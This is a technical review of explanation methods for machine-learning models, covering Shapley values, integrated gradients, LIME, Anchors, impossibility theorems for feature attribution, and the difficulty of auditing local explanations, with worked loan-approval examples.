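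The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 short texts from TweetEval, a collection of classification tasks on tweets. The networks were all older designs, with two ResNets and a Vision Transformer for images and RoBERTa for text. On images, LIME and another scoring method, SHAP, were more stable than two gradient-based methods, and all four were more stable than a random choice of patches. On text, the differences were much less clear.

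An earlier method, MuS, proves hard stability by averaging the network's output over copies of the input with features randomly blanked out. If each copy keeps a quarter of the features on average, the guarantee covers at most two restored features, and the averaging makes the network less accurate. Jin and colleagues' sampling works on the original network and gives informative results for much larger numbers of features. They found that milder averaging, which keeps at least half the features, generally made explanations more stable.

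They also offer a sampling test for hard stability. If 459 random restorations all leave the decision unchanged, we can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1% of restorations would change it. Unlike a verifier's proof, this test does not rule out exceptions.

The stability rate compares each decision with the one for the blanked-out image, not the original, so an explanation that consistently leads the network to the wrong answer would count as stable. A large r can also be misleading because, with 147 hidden patches, most sets of up to 100 patches contain around 73. Choosing uniformly among these sets therefore mainly tests the effect of restoring about half of the hidden patches.

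### Which inputs to draw

Every probability in this section depends on the distribution used to draw random inputs. For (1,1,1,0,0), fixing nothing preserves the approval with probability 0.50 if each criterion is set by a fair coin toss. The probability rises to 0.78 if each criterion independently has a 10% chance of differing from the applicant's value. Koriche and colleagues use similar distributions, with a parameter that controls how closely the random inputs cluster around the original. A claim about "98% of similar applicants" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how those applicants are drawn.

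Most of the theory assumes that features are independent, which produces inputs that cannot occur. For a network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, Koriche and Bounia's best three-feature explanation uses whether the defendant is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are in the under-25 age category. Their method draws these features independently, so its calculations include defendants who are both over 31 and under 25. The reported error of 0.138 therefore partly reflects the network's outputs for impossible defendants.

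The problem is worse with images. If we fix 100 pixels of a handwritten digit and draw the other 684 independently, we get a few strokes surrounded by static. With a thousand samples, we could accurately estimate how the network responds to static, but we would learn almost nothing about how it responds to other digits.

Wäldchen and colleagues show that drawing realistic inputs, the obvious solution, can hide a fault in the classifier. Imagine a classifier that is supposed to detect boats but detects water instead. If the distribution contains only pictures of boats on water, every input drawn with the boat's pixels fixed has water around the boat, so the classifier still answers "boat". The boat then looks like a good reason, although the classifier would also answer "boat" for other objects on water. If the surroundings vary independently of the boat, only fixing the water preserves the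 answer, which reveals the fault.

The right distribution therefore depends on the purpose. Realistic inputs suit someone who wants to predict decisions in ordinary use, but finding a model's hidden dependence on the background requires inputs that break the usual correlations, even if few of them would ever occur. Methods that use realistic distributions also tend to lose some of the mathematical guarantees. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) contrasts a heuristic that measures probability under a data distribution with methods whose explanations are provably short and precise under a uniform distribution.

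Rare inputs are a problem whichever distribution we choose, because they may be the ones that matter most. Suppose one pattern in a five-by-five patch of black and white pixels makes a network misread a digit. If the pixels are drawn independently at random, that pattern appears about once in 34 million draws, so a reason that leaves the patch free could have a probability above 0.9999999 of preserving the decision. An attacker who knows the pattern can still change the decision every time. Patches like this made exact reasons so long, and a probabilistic reason is shorter partly because it does not have to rule them out.

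An auditor can partly protect rare groups of people by sampling each group separately and reporting a probability for each, instead of one figure dominated by the majority. For 100 groups, about 2,000 samples from each would put every estimate within 0.05 of the truth, with 99% confidence. But this requires enough realistic data about each group to sample from, and it protects only the groups the auditor thought to check.

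## Feature scores: Shapley values and integrated gradients

A sufficient reason shows which features determine a decision, but not how much each contributed. Feature scores, also called attributions, assign a number to each contribution. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

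### The Shapley value

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) treat the features of an input x as the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values from x and all the others vary at random. If S is empty, this is the average over all inputs. If S contains all n features, it is f(x). The Shapley value of feature i is

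φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

To interpret the weights, suppose we reveal the features of x one at a time in a random order and recalculate the average output after each one. A feature's score is the change in the average output when we reveal that feature, averaged over all orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties:

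- Efficiency: the scores add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between this output and the average output.
- Symmetry: two features that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never has any effect scores zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to show why a method must consider every set of features. If only one value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero. If both are hidden, the result is 1 with probability ¾. The Shapley value divides the remaining ¼ equally, giving each feature ⅛.

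Now take the applicant (1,1,1,0,0) under the loan rule. If a coin toss decides each hidden criterion, the probability of approval starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 once we have revealed everything. The average change from revealing one criterion depends on how many we have already revealed:

| Criteria already revealed | Change from a met criterion | Change from an unmet criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
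| 1 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| 2 | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.19 |
| 4 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.267 | −0.15 |

Three scores of 0.267 and two of −0.15 add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

### Do scores for irrelevant features mislead?

The two unmet criteria each score −0.15, although neither belongs to any minimal sufficient reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a decision if at least one minimal sufficient reason contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. They object that Shapley values can give irrelevant features a non-zero score and relevant features a score of zero.

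An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score in absolute value. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has a high income, a steady job and savings. An applicant with no guarantor gets a loan because of the other three features, which form the only minimal sufficient reason. If coin tosses set the hidden features, each of those three scores 0.23, while the missing guarantor scores −0.27. Ranking the features by the size of their scores would put the irrelevant guarantor first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with arbitrarily many features, but leaves open how common such models are.

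One reply is that Štrumbelj and Kononenko designed the scores to divide up the difference between one prediction and the average. They interpret a negative score as meaning that the feature pushes the output down. Only one in eight applicants without a guarantor gets a loan from this lender, so the score of −0.27 correctly reflects a disadvantage that the applicant overcame.

But the sign does not always make this clear. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has savings and no debts. An applicant with a guarantor, savings and debts gets a loan. The guarantor is enough for approval, and the savings could not have helped someone with debts. Yet savings score +0.04, because they help an average applicant whose debts we have not yet revealed. The score is consistent with the definition, but it does not mean that the savings helped this applicant.

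The scores also depend on what we compare the applicant with. Instead of setting hidden features by coin toss, we can give them the values of one fixed input, called a baseline. If the baseline is someone who misses all five criteria, the scores for (1,1,1,0,0) are ⅓ for each met criterion and zero for each unmet one, in line with the minimal sufficient reason. If the baseline meets all five, every score is zero, because the lender approves both applicants and there is no difference to divide among the features. The first baseline has the same problem for someone who meets only two criteria, because the lender would refuse both applicants.

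Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. It requires a list of all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision, and a single decision can have an astronomical number of them. In a later paper, Bassan, Huang and colleagues prefer sufficient reasons because people often find additive scores hard to interpret. They cite studies in which people predicted a model's behaviour better with explanations in the form of conditions than with additive scores.

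Huang and Marques-Silva are right that Shapley values are the wrong tool for an applicant who wants to know what settled the decision. A lender could still use them to see how an applicant's features compare with the average, as long as it states the comparison.

### Which models have scores that are quick to compute

The formula involves 2^n sets of features, and each v(S) is an average over many inputs. For some models, though, a much faster method gives the same answer.

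Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if the features are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from efficiency, since the average is f(x) minus the sum of the scores. For the other direction, the proof recovers the scores from a small number of averages:

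1. Set each feature to its value in x with probability q, and otherwise draw it at random. The model's average output is then a weighted sum of the values v(S), and the weight of each set depends only on its size.
2. Repeat this for n different values of q. This gives enough linear equations to find the total of v(S) over all sets of each size.
3. Do this once with feature i fixed at its value in x and once with it random. The differences between the totals give its score.

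Feature scores are easy to compute for linear regression because the model's average output is its output for the average input. A feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Scores are also easy to compute for decision trees. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the average output is the sum of the leaves' outputs, each weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf.

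Logistic regression passes the same kind of weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. The curve makes exact scores #P-hard to compute, even if every feature is a fair coin toss, because the model's average output could be used to count the ways of splitting a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Like the earlier hardness results for scorecards, this one depends on large numbers and doesn't apply when the weights are small whole numbers.

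*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores on a class of logical circuits that includes decision trees. It also proves that computing them is #P-hard for lists of if-then rules.

Real features are usually correlated, which leaves two common ways to define v(S). Conditional SHAP draws the hidden features from realistic inputs that agree with x on S. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the features in S, so it can create impossible combinations. Suppose a form records in two places whether an applicant is over 30, the two answers always agree, and the model uses only one of them. If half of all applicants are over 30 and the model approves only those applicants, interventional SHAP gives an approved applicant 0.5 for the answer the model uses and zero for the other.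 Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each answer, even though the model uses only one.

The definitions also differ in how hard they are to compute. The table combines results from Van den Broeck and colleagues and from *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns use a fixed dataset as the distribution.

| Model | Independent features | Dataset, interventional | Dataset, conditional |
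|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | P | P | Intractable |
| Tree ensembles that decide by vote | Intractable | Intractable | Intractable |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Intractable | Intractable | Intractable |

With a fixed dataset, computing conditional SHAP values is #P-hard even for a model that outputs one of its features. One pass through the data gives v(S) for any single set, but there are too many sets to evaluate them all. TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree models, is fast because it typically computes the interventional version. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues find that computing SHAP values is hard even with a single fixed baseline.

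### What sampling guarantees

For other models, we can estimate the scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method for feature i is:

1. Choose a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Build an input that takes its values from x for the features before i in the order, and from y for the rest.
3. Run the model on this input twice, once with feature i's value from x and once with its value from y, and record the difference.
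4. Repeat many times and average the differences.

For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, about 65,000 repetitions per feature are enough for 99% of the estimates to fall within 0.01 of the exact scores. The number of repetitions needed per feature does not depend on how many features there are.

However, an error of 0.01 is often too large when there are many features. If the scores of 784 pixels add up to 0.5, the average score is about 0.0006. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many repetitions, or about 650 million per pixel in the worst case. Real models usually need fewer, because most features rarely change the output. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features, the variance, which determines the number of repetitions, was on average at most a thousandth of its worst-case value.

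An error that is small relative to the score is harder to guarantee. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee this for every list of if-then rules, even if each rule has at most two conditions. Such a method also cannot always determine which of two features has the higher score. A ranking based on estimates may therefore be wrong wherever the scores are close. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact scores on logical circuits, the two rankings almost never matched.

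*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is still generally feasible only for models whose structure an algorithm can exploit. A recent alternative is to fit a simpler function to v and calculate the scores from that function.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid sets of features altogether. The method, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, moves in a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input x. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature. The score of feature i is

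IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over a few dozen points replaces the integral, so the method is far cheaper than estimating Shapley values. It requires a model whose output has slopes. The loan rule's yes/no output is flat except where it jumps, so the method would have to use an underlying score.

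If the model is smooth enough, these scores also add up to f(x) − f(b), but they can divide the total differently from Shapley values. For example, let f = x₁² × x₂, with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,1). At the point (α, α), the slopes are 2α² and α², which integrate to ⅔ and ⅓ as α goes from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are ½ each, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, and neither division is obviously wrong.

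### When scores are no better than guessing

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, medical researchers found that some eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had Shapley values near zero, and concluded that these criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses this example and proves that such conclusions can be unfounded.

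Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline, which may be one input or a distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

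The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. Choose any two possible responses, such as "rises" and "falls". Someone sees only the scores for x and has to decide which response the model has. They may use any rule, including a random one. Let p be the probability that they correctly answer "rises" for the rising model on which their rule does worst, and let q be the equivalent probability for falling models. Then

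p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, and always answering "rises" gives p = 1 and q = 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The two conditions are that the baseline sometimes gives the feature a value more than δ away from its current one, and that the set of possible models includes functions that have the chosen response near x and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

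The proof constructs models that behave differently near x but get the same score. Suppose income is on a scale from 0 to 1, the applicant's income is 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Consider two models that join these points with straight lines:

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

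Completeness gives income a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models, but a small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B. Changing model A's output at the baseline to 0.8 would turn the score into −0.3 without changing the output at any income near the applicant's. The general proof does the same for any score by using linearity to isolate one feature, then adjusting the slope far from x until the average over the baseline has the required value.

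### How much depends on the model being free to change

This construction only works if we can infer little about the model's behaviour near x from its behaviour far away. If we know the model is linear, for example, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers the weight exactly.

A weaker assumption helps with only some questions. Suppose we know that the output either never falls or never rises as income increases, but not which. If the applicant earns more than the baseline, a positive score then shows that income helps, which rules out model B. It doesn't show that a small raise would help, because the output could rise up to 0.4 and stay flat from there. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that merely limiting how steep the model can be does not help.

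The theorem is also about the worst case, so a reader could do well on most models that lenders train and still have no guarantee. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For the input x = 1 and a range of baselines, the score and the slope differ in sign for between 25% and 50% of these models.

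They also tested neural networks on five tables of data and three collections of small images, retraining each network ten times. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature, usually within 10% of its range, would increase the output. Another was to identify the features that the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

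The results on raising or lowering a feature partly reflect how the test used the scores. It predicted that raising a feature would help if its score was above some threshold, without checking whether the feature was above or below the baseline. In a linear model that favours income, someone with a below-average income gets a negative score, so this test would tend to recommend earning less, although the score, read correctly, implies that earning more would help. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, because no feature can be below its minimum. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it allows rules that take the input and baseline into account.

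### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether the output responds to a feature, we can try random values of that feature near its current one and check whether the output changes.

This test comes with a guarantee if we know how steep the model can be. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least 0.01 when the feature rises by up to 0.05. If such a change exists, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so trying eleven random feature values in the range will reveal it with a probability above 90%. If the feature has no effect, the test will never report one.

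For ten features that can change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for over 90% sensitivity. That is fewer than the 130,000 runs needed in the worst case to estimate one Shapley value to within 0.01. But the runs required grow exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits specific questions about a few features, not a search through all 784 pixels for any combination that matters.

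### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even exact scores for one model may not hold for the next version. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores across many inputs. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher importance in the model.
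- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose income matters more than debt in one model, and debt matters more in another. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking then has to put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

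The theorem is almost immediate to prove, so its importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues argue that retraining will reverse it when two features are correlated and interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged and the training procedure favours neither. Each feature should then come first half the time. The argument is partly informal because it assumes, without a full proof, that exact ties almost never occur.

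Correlation alone does not make rankings unstable. If income predicts repayment much better than debt does, income may rank first in every model, however closely the two are correlated. Still, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, two retrained models ranked the features in different orders 48% of the time.

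How much the scores of two correlated features differ depends on the training method. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The feature it uses first accounts for most of the information the two share, so the other adds less. For a correlation of ρ, an idealised calculation gives the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the second, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. In experiments that counted how often the trees used each feature, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. Random forests train their trees independently, so the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

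Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their importance scores, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then get roughly equal scores and are ranked as tied. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter for predicting an outcome in general. It is less suitable for a lender explaining a refusal, because only one of the models assessed the applicant, and that model may have relied almost entirely on one of the tied features.

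## Local approximations and the size of the region they cover

A feature can have a positive score even if raising it would lower the model's output. Local approximations are meant to avoid this problem by describing how the model behaves near one input. They replace the model with a much simpler one, such as a linear formula, that should give almost the same outputs for inputs close to that one. People who present these explanations rarely say how close the inputs have to be.

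### How LIME, gradients and Anchors work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the model on made-up inputs and fits a linear model to the results. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the version for tables of data:

1. Divide each feature's range into brackets, by default four that each contain a quarter of the training data.
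2. Create new inputs by picking a random bracket for each feature and drawing a value from it.
3. Run the model on each new input. Give more weight to inputs close to x, the input to explain. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Convert each new input into yes/no features that record whether each value is in the same bracket as x's value.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the original model's output from these yes/no features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

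The bandwidth is hard to choose. If it is very large, LIME fits one linear model to the whole input space. If it is very small, only inputs in the same brackets as x count, so the yes/no features never vary and LIME has nothing to compare.

Moderate bandwidths can also mislead. Suppose a model adds one point for every £1,000 of income, and incomes follow a bell curve with a mean of £30,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000. An applicant who earns £35,000 falls in the bracket from £30,000 to about £36,700. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives income a coefficient of +3.2 at a bandwidth of £20,000, zero at about £6,950, and −1.9 at £4,000. The coefficient compares the average output inside the bracket with the average outside it, where higher and lower incomes can cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope,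 but the multiplier can be zero. The standard software measures distance by checking which brackets match, so this example does not apply to it exactly.

Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each feature at x. These slopes define the flat surface that touches the model's output there. An important feature can have a slope of zero. For example, if income strongly affects the output up to £50,000 but has no effect above that, its slope is zero for someone who earns £60,000. Slopes can also change erratically between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad reduces both problems by adding random noise to many copies of x and averaging their slopes.

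Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, searches for a rule such as "income above £40,000 and debt below £5,000". The model should make the same decision for nearly every input that satisfies the rule. With numerical features, the rule defines a box around x, and the approximation inside the box is a constant decision. Anchors gives priority to rules that cover more inputs. It evaluates rules by sampling, which is why so many of its explanations failed when a verifier tested whether they were sufficient.

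### One framework and a no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods solve the same problem. Each method draws inputs from a neighbourhood of an input x and chooses the linear model g with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far g is from the original model f. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss they use.

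| Method | How it draws nearby inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Blanks out random sets of features, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP scores | Blanks out random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Blanks out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME | Adds random noise to every feature | Outputs |
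| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to every feature | Slopes |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies x by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies x by a number just below 1 | Slopes |

Anchors is not on the list because its approximation is a constant instead of a linear model.

The framework helps explain why different methods often disagree about the same decision. Suppose a linear model awards two points for every £1,000 of savings, and an applicant has £20,000. The three methods that add noise give savings a score of 2, the model's weight. The others give 40, the weight times the applicant's savings in thousands of pounds. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how many points each extra £1,000 adds, while the second measures how many points the applicant's savings add in total.

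Blanking out features can also miss an effect, because it compares only two values of each feature. If the output is sin(πx) and x = 1, the output is zero both at x = 1 and when x is blanked out to 0, so LIME would assign the feature no effect.

Let G be the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over the whole input space. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem states that for any explanation g in G, however accurate it is near x, there is another neighbourhood where its worst-case loss is at least d(f, G).

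For example, suppose a model scores patients by how many degrees their temperature is from 37°C, and temperatures range from 35°C to 39°C. The best straight line for the whole range predicts a score of 1 at every temperature and is never wrong by more than 1 point. For a patient at 38°C, the explanation "each extra degree adds a point" is exact from 37°C to 39°C, but at 35°C it predicts −2 when the score is 2.

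The theorem holds because g belongs to G, so its worst-case loss over the whole input space is at least d(f, G), and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains the input where this loss occurs. Calling one explanation "the best" is therefore meaningless without specifying a neighbourhood. The theorem does not show that local explanations are usually wrong, because the worst-case input might be far from x and might never occur in practice.

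A method can score well on a benchmark simply because both change the inputs in the same way. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as its health and economic statistics, and tested how well each explanation method identified unimportant features. When they tested this by setting features to zero, the methods that blank out or rescale features did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

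### Local loss and locality

To compare explanations that cover different regions, we need to measure both their accuracy and their reach. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe a local explanation of x as a region R that contains x, together with a simple classifier g for that region. With z drawn from the data distribution, they define:

- local loss: P( g(z) ≠ f(z) | z is in R ), the share of cases in the region that the explanation gets wrong;
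- local mass: P( z is in R ), the share of all cases that fall in the region;
- locality: the smallest local mass of any explanation the method gives.

Under the original loan rule, each minimal sufficient reason covers four of the 32 possible applicants. If all applicants are equally likely, the local loss is zero and the locality is 1/8. For the larger version that requires 51 of 101 criteria, the local loss is still zero, but each reason covers only about one in 2 × 10^15 applicants.

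A region R can be too small or too large to be useful. If R contains only x, an explanation that just repeats the decision the applicant already knows has zero loss. If R contains every input, g has to match the whole model, which a simple g cannot do when the model is complex. The loan rule is an exception because "meets at least three criteria" is itself a linear formula, so a linear explanation can be exact with a locality of 1. No size is ideal in general, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat local mass as a property to report rather than a score to maximise.

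They also choose a threshold γ, such as 10%, and measure the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. They don't average the local loss over applicants, because an average can hide a few very bad explanations.

Smaller regions usually allow better approximations. Koriche and colleagues found that their linear explanations became more accurate as they sampled inputs closer to the original, except on the COMPAS data, where the model had little local structure to capture. They also found that about 1,000 samples were enough in practice for an explanation on the Adult dataset, although their theorem would require around 10^11 to guarantee an error below 0.01. More samples could not reduce the remaining error, which came from limiting the explanation to five coefficients.

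### Three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an example to show how small a region may have to be for a local approximation to be accurate there. The data have d features and lie on three spheres with the same centre. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. A case is equally likely to come from each sphere. The model outputs "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two.

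An explanation for a point on the outer sphere might use a linear classifier within a ball around that point. A large ball contains parts of all three spheres, and no flat boundary can separate these curved surfaces well. A ball small enough to avoid this problem contains very little data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. This limit on the mass is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and about one in 10^47 with 100.

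The limit shrinks so quickly because of the geometry of spheres. For angles θ up to 90 degrees, the part of a sphere within θ of a given point makes up at most ½(sin θ)^(d−1) of its surface. If sin θ is 1/3, each additional feature divides this bound by three.

This example shows the weakness of linear explanations, but the model itself is easy to explain. The rule "answer no if the distance from the centre is exactly 1" is short and right for every case. A method that could use distance as a feature would explain the model easily.

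The spheres also have as many dimensions as there are features, but real data may vary in fewer. If the same three spheres lay in a ten-dimensional flat slice of a space with 1,000 features, the limit would be one in 20,000, the same as with ten features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not give a general analysis of data with low effective dimension, so the size of accurate regions for real data is partly an empirical question.

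They expect the regions for images to be extremely small, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it. A SmoothGrad heat map follows the outlines of one photograph, so the linear classifier it implies would probably fail on almost any other photograph. For images, Anchors tests its rules by superimposing parts of the original on other pictures, which produces images that would never occur naturally. They consider Anchors useful and auditable on tabular data with few features.

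### Unstable and manipulated explanations

Researchers found problems with local explanations soon after the methods became popular. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews the early experiments, all of which used models that are now old. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018 that small changes to an input could change its explanation, and that methods such as LIME, which sample altered inputs, were less consistent than gradient methods. Rahnama and Boström found that LIME was also sensitive to shifts in the data distribution.

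Another experiment tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on similar inputs. Arora and colleagues asked participants to edit hotel reviews so that the language model BERT became less confident in its classification, but human readers could still tell whether the review was positive. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients did not help. Participants did significantly better when they saw the coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions.

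Other researchers manipulated explanations on purpose. Several groups altered an image's heat map almost at will by making changes to the image that were too small for people to notice. Slack and colleagues built models for which LIME and SHAP gave misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, so a dishonest lender could build a model that uses race for realistic applicants but ignores it for made-up ones. The explanation would then describe only the harmless behaviour. Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term "fairwashing" for explanations that make a biased model look fair.

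A newer model would not prevent this kind of deception, because the company would still control both the model and the explanation. Someone outside the company has to check whether the explanation matches the model.

### What an outsider can check

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz proposed in 2022 that people who receive identical explanations should receive identical decisions. This test works for rules that apply to many people, but not for gradients, which are slightly different for every applicant.

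Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore consider an auditor who collects random cases, each with its decision and explanation, but cannot run the model. A campaign group that gathers decision letters from loan applicants is in roughly this position. Their auditor also knows the region each explanation covers, which real letters seldom state.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall in its region. With n cases and a local mass of λ, about nλ will fall there. In the three-spheres example with ten features, the auditor would need about two million cases to expect 100 in a region at the limit. With 20 features, they would need 116 billion, or about 14 times the world's population.

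Combining evidence from many regions does not always make up for having only a few test cases in each. If an auditor sees one test case per region and the explanations are wrong in 10% of these cases, every explanation might be wrong about 10% of its region, or half of them might be perfect and the other half wrong about 20% of theirs. Two test cases per region would distinguish these possibilities, because the explanation would be wrong in both cases more often in the second situation. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder examples in which having fewer than some number m of test cases per region gives no information about which possibility is true, and m grows as the auditor demands more precision.

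Their theorem holds for almost any data distribution with at least one continuous feature. For every auditing method, there are a model and a set of Anchors-style explanations with locality λ for which the auditor fails at least a third of the time, if the number of cases is at most

c₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − c₁ε) ).

Here ε is the auditor's tolerance for error, which must be below 1/48, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the required number of cases is roughly inversely proportional to the locality.

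The constants in the bound matter unless the locality is very small. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a locality of one in 20,000, the bound in the detailed proof is only about four cases. With a locality of one in 10^47, it is about 10^40. The theorem therefore rules out audits when the locality is extremely small, but its bound is too weak to do so at moderate localities.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that works when the locality is large enough. It splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

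1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold γ and ε₂ is the tolerance on the share of bad explanations. This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

A particular company may be easier to audit than the worst case. Locality is a minimum, so one unusual applicant with a tiny region can make it very small even if everyone else's explanation covers thousands of people. An auditor could still test most of those explanations. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) nevertheless supports the general conclusion. It studies how to estimate the average decision in the region around each case, which an audit of Anchors requires. It also links the difficulty to very small regions, because many cases can then fall outside one another's regions.

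An auditor who can run the model has a much easier task, because they can generate inputs inside the region instead of waiting for applicants who fall there. As with probabilistic reasons, about a thousand runs give a good estimate of the local loss, however small the region is. The auditor still needs a way to generate realistic inputs and assurance that the company uses the same model for its customers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a third party with greater access the only way forward, but do not specify exactly what access it needs.

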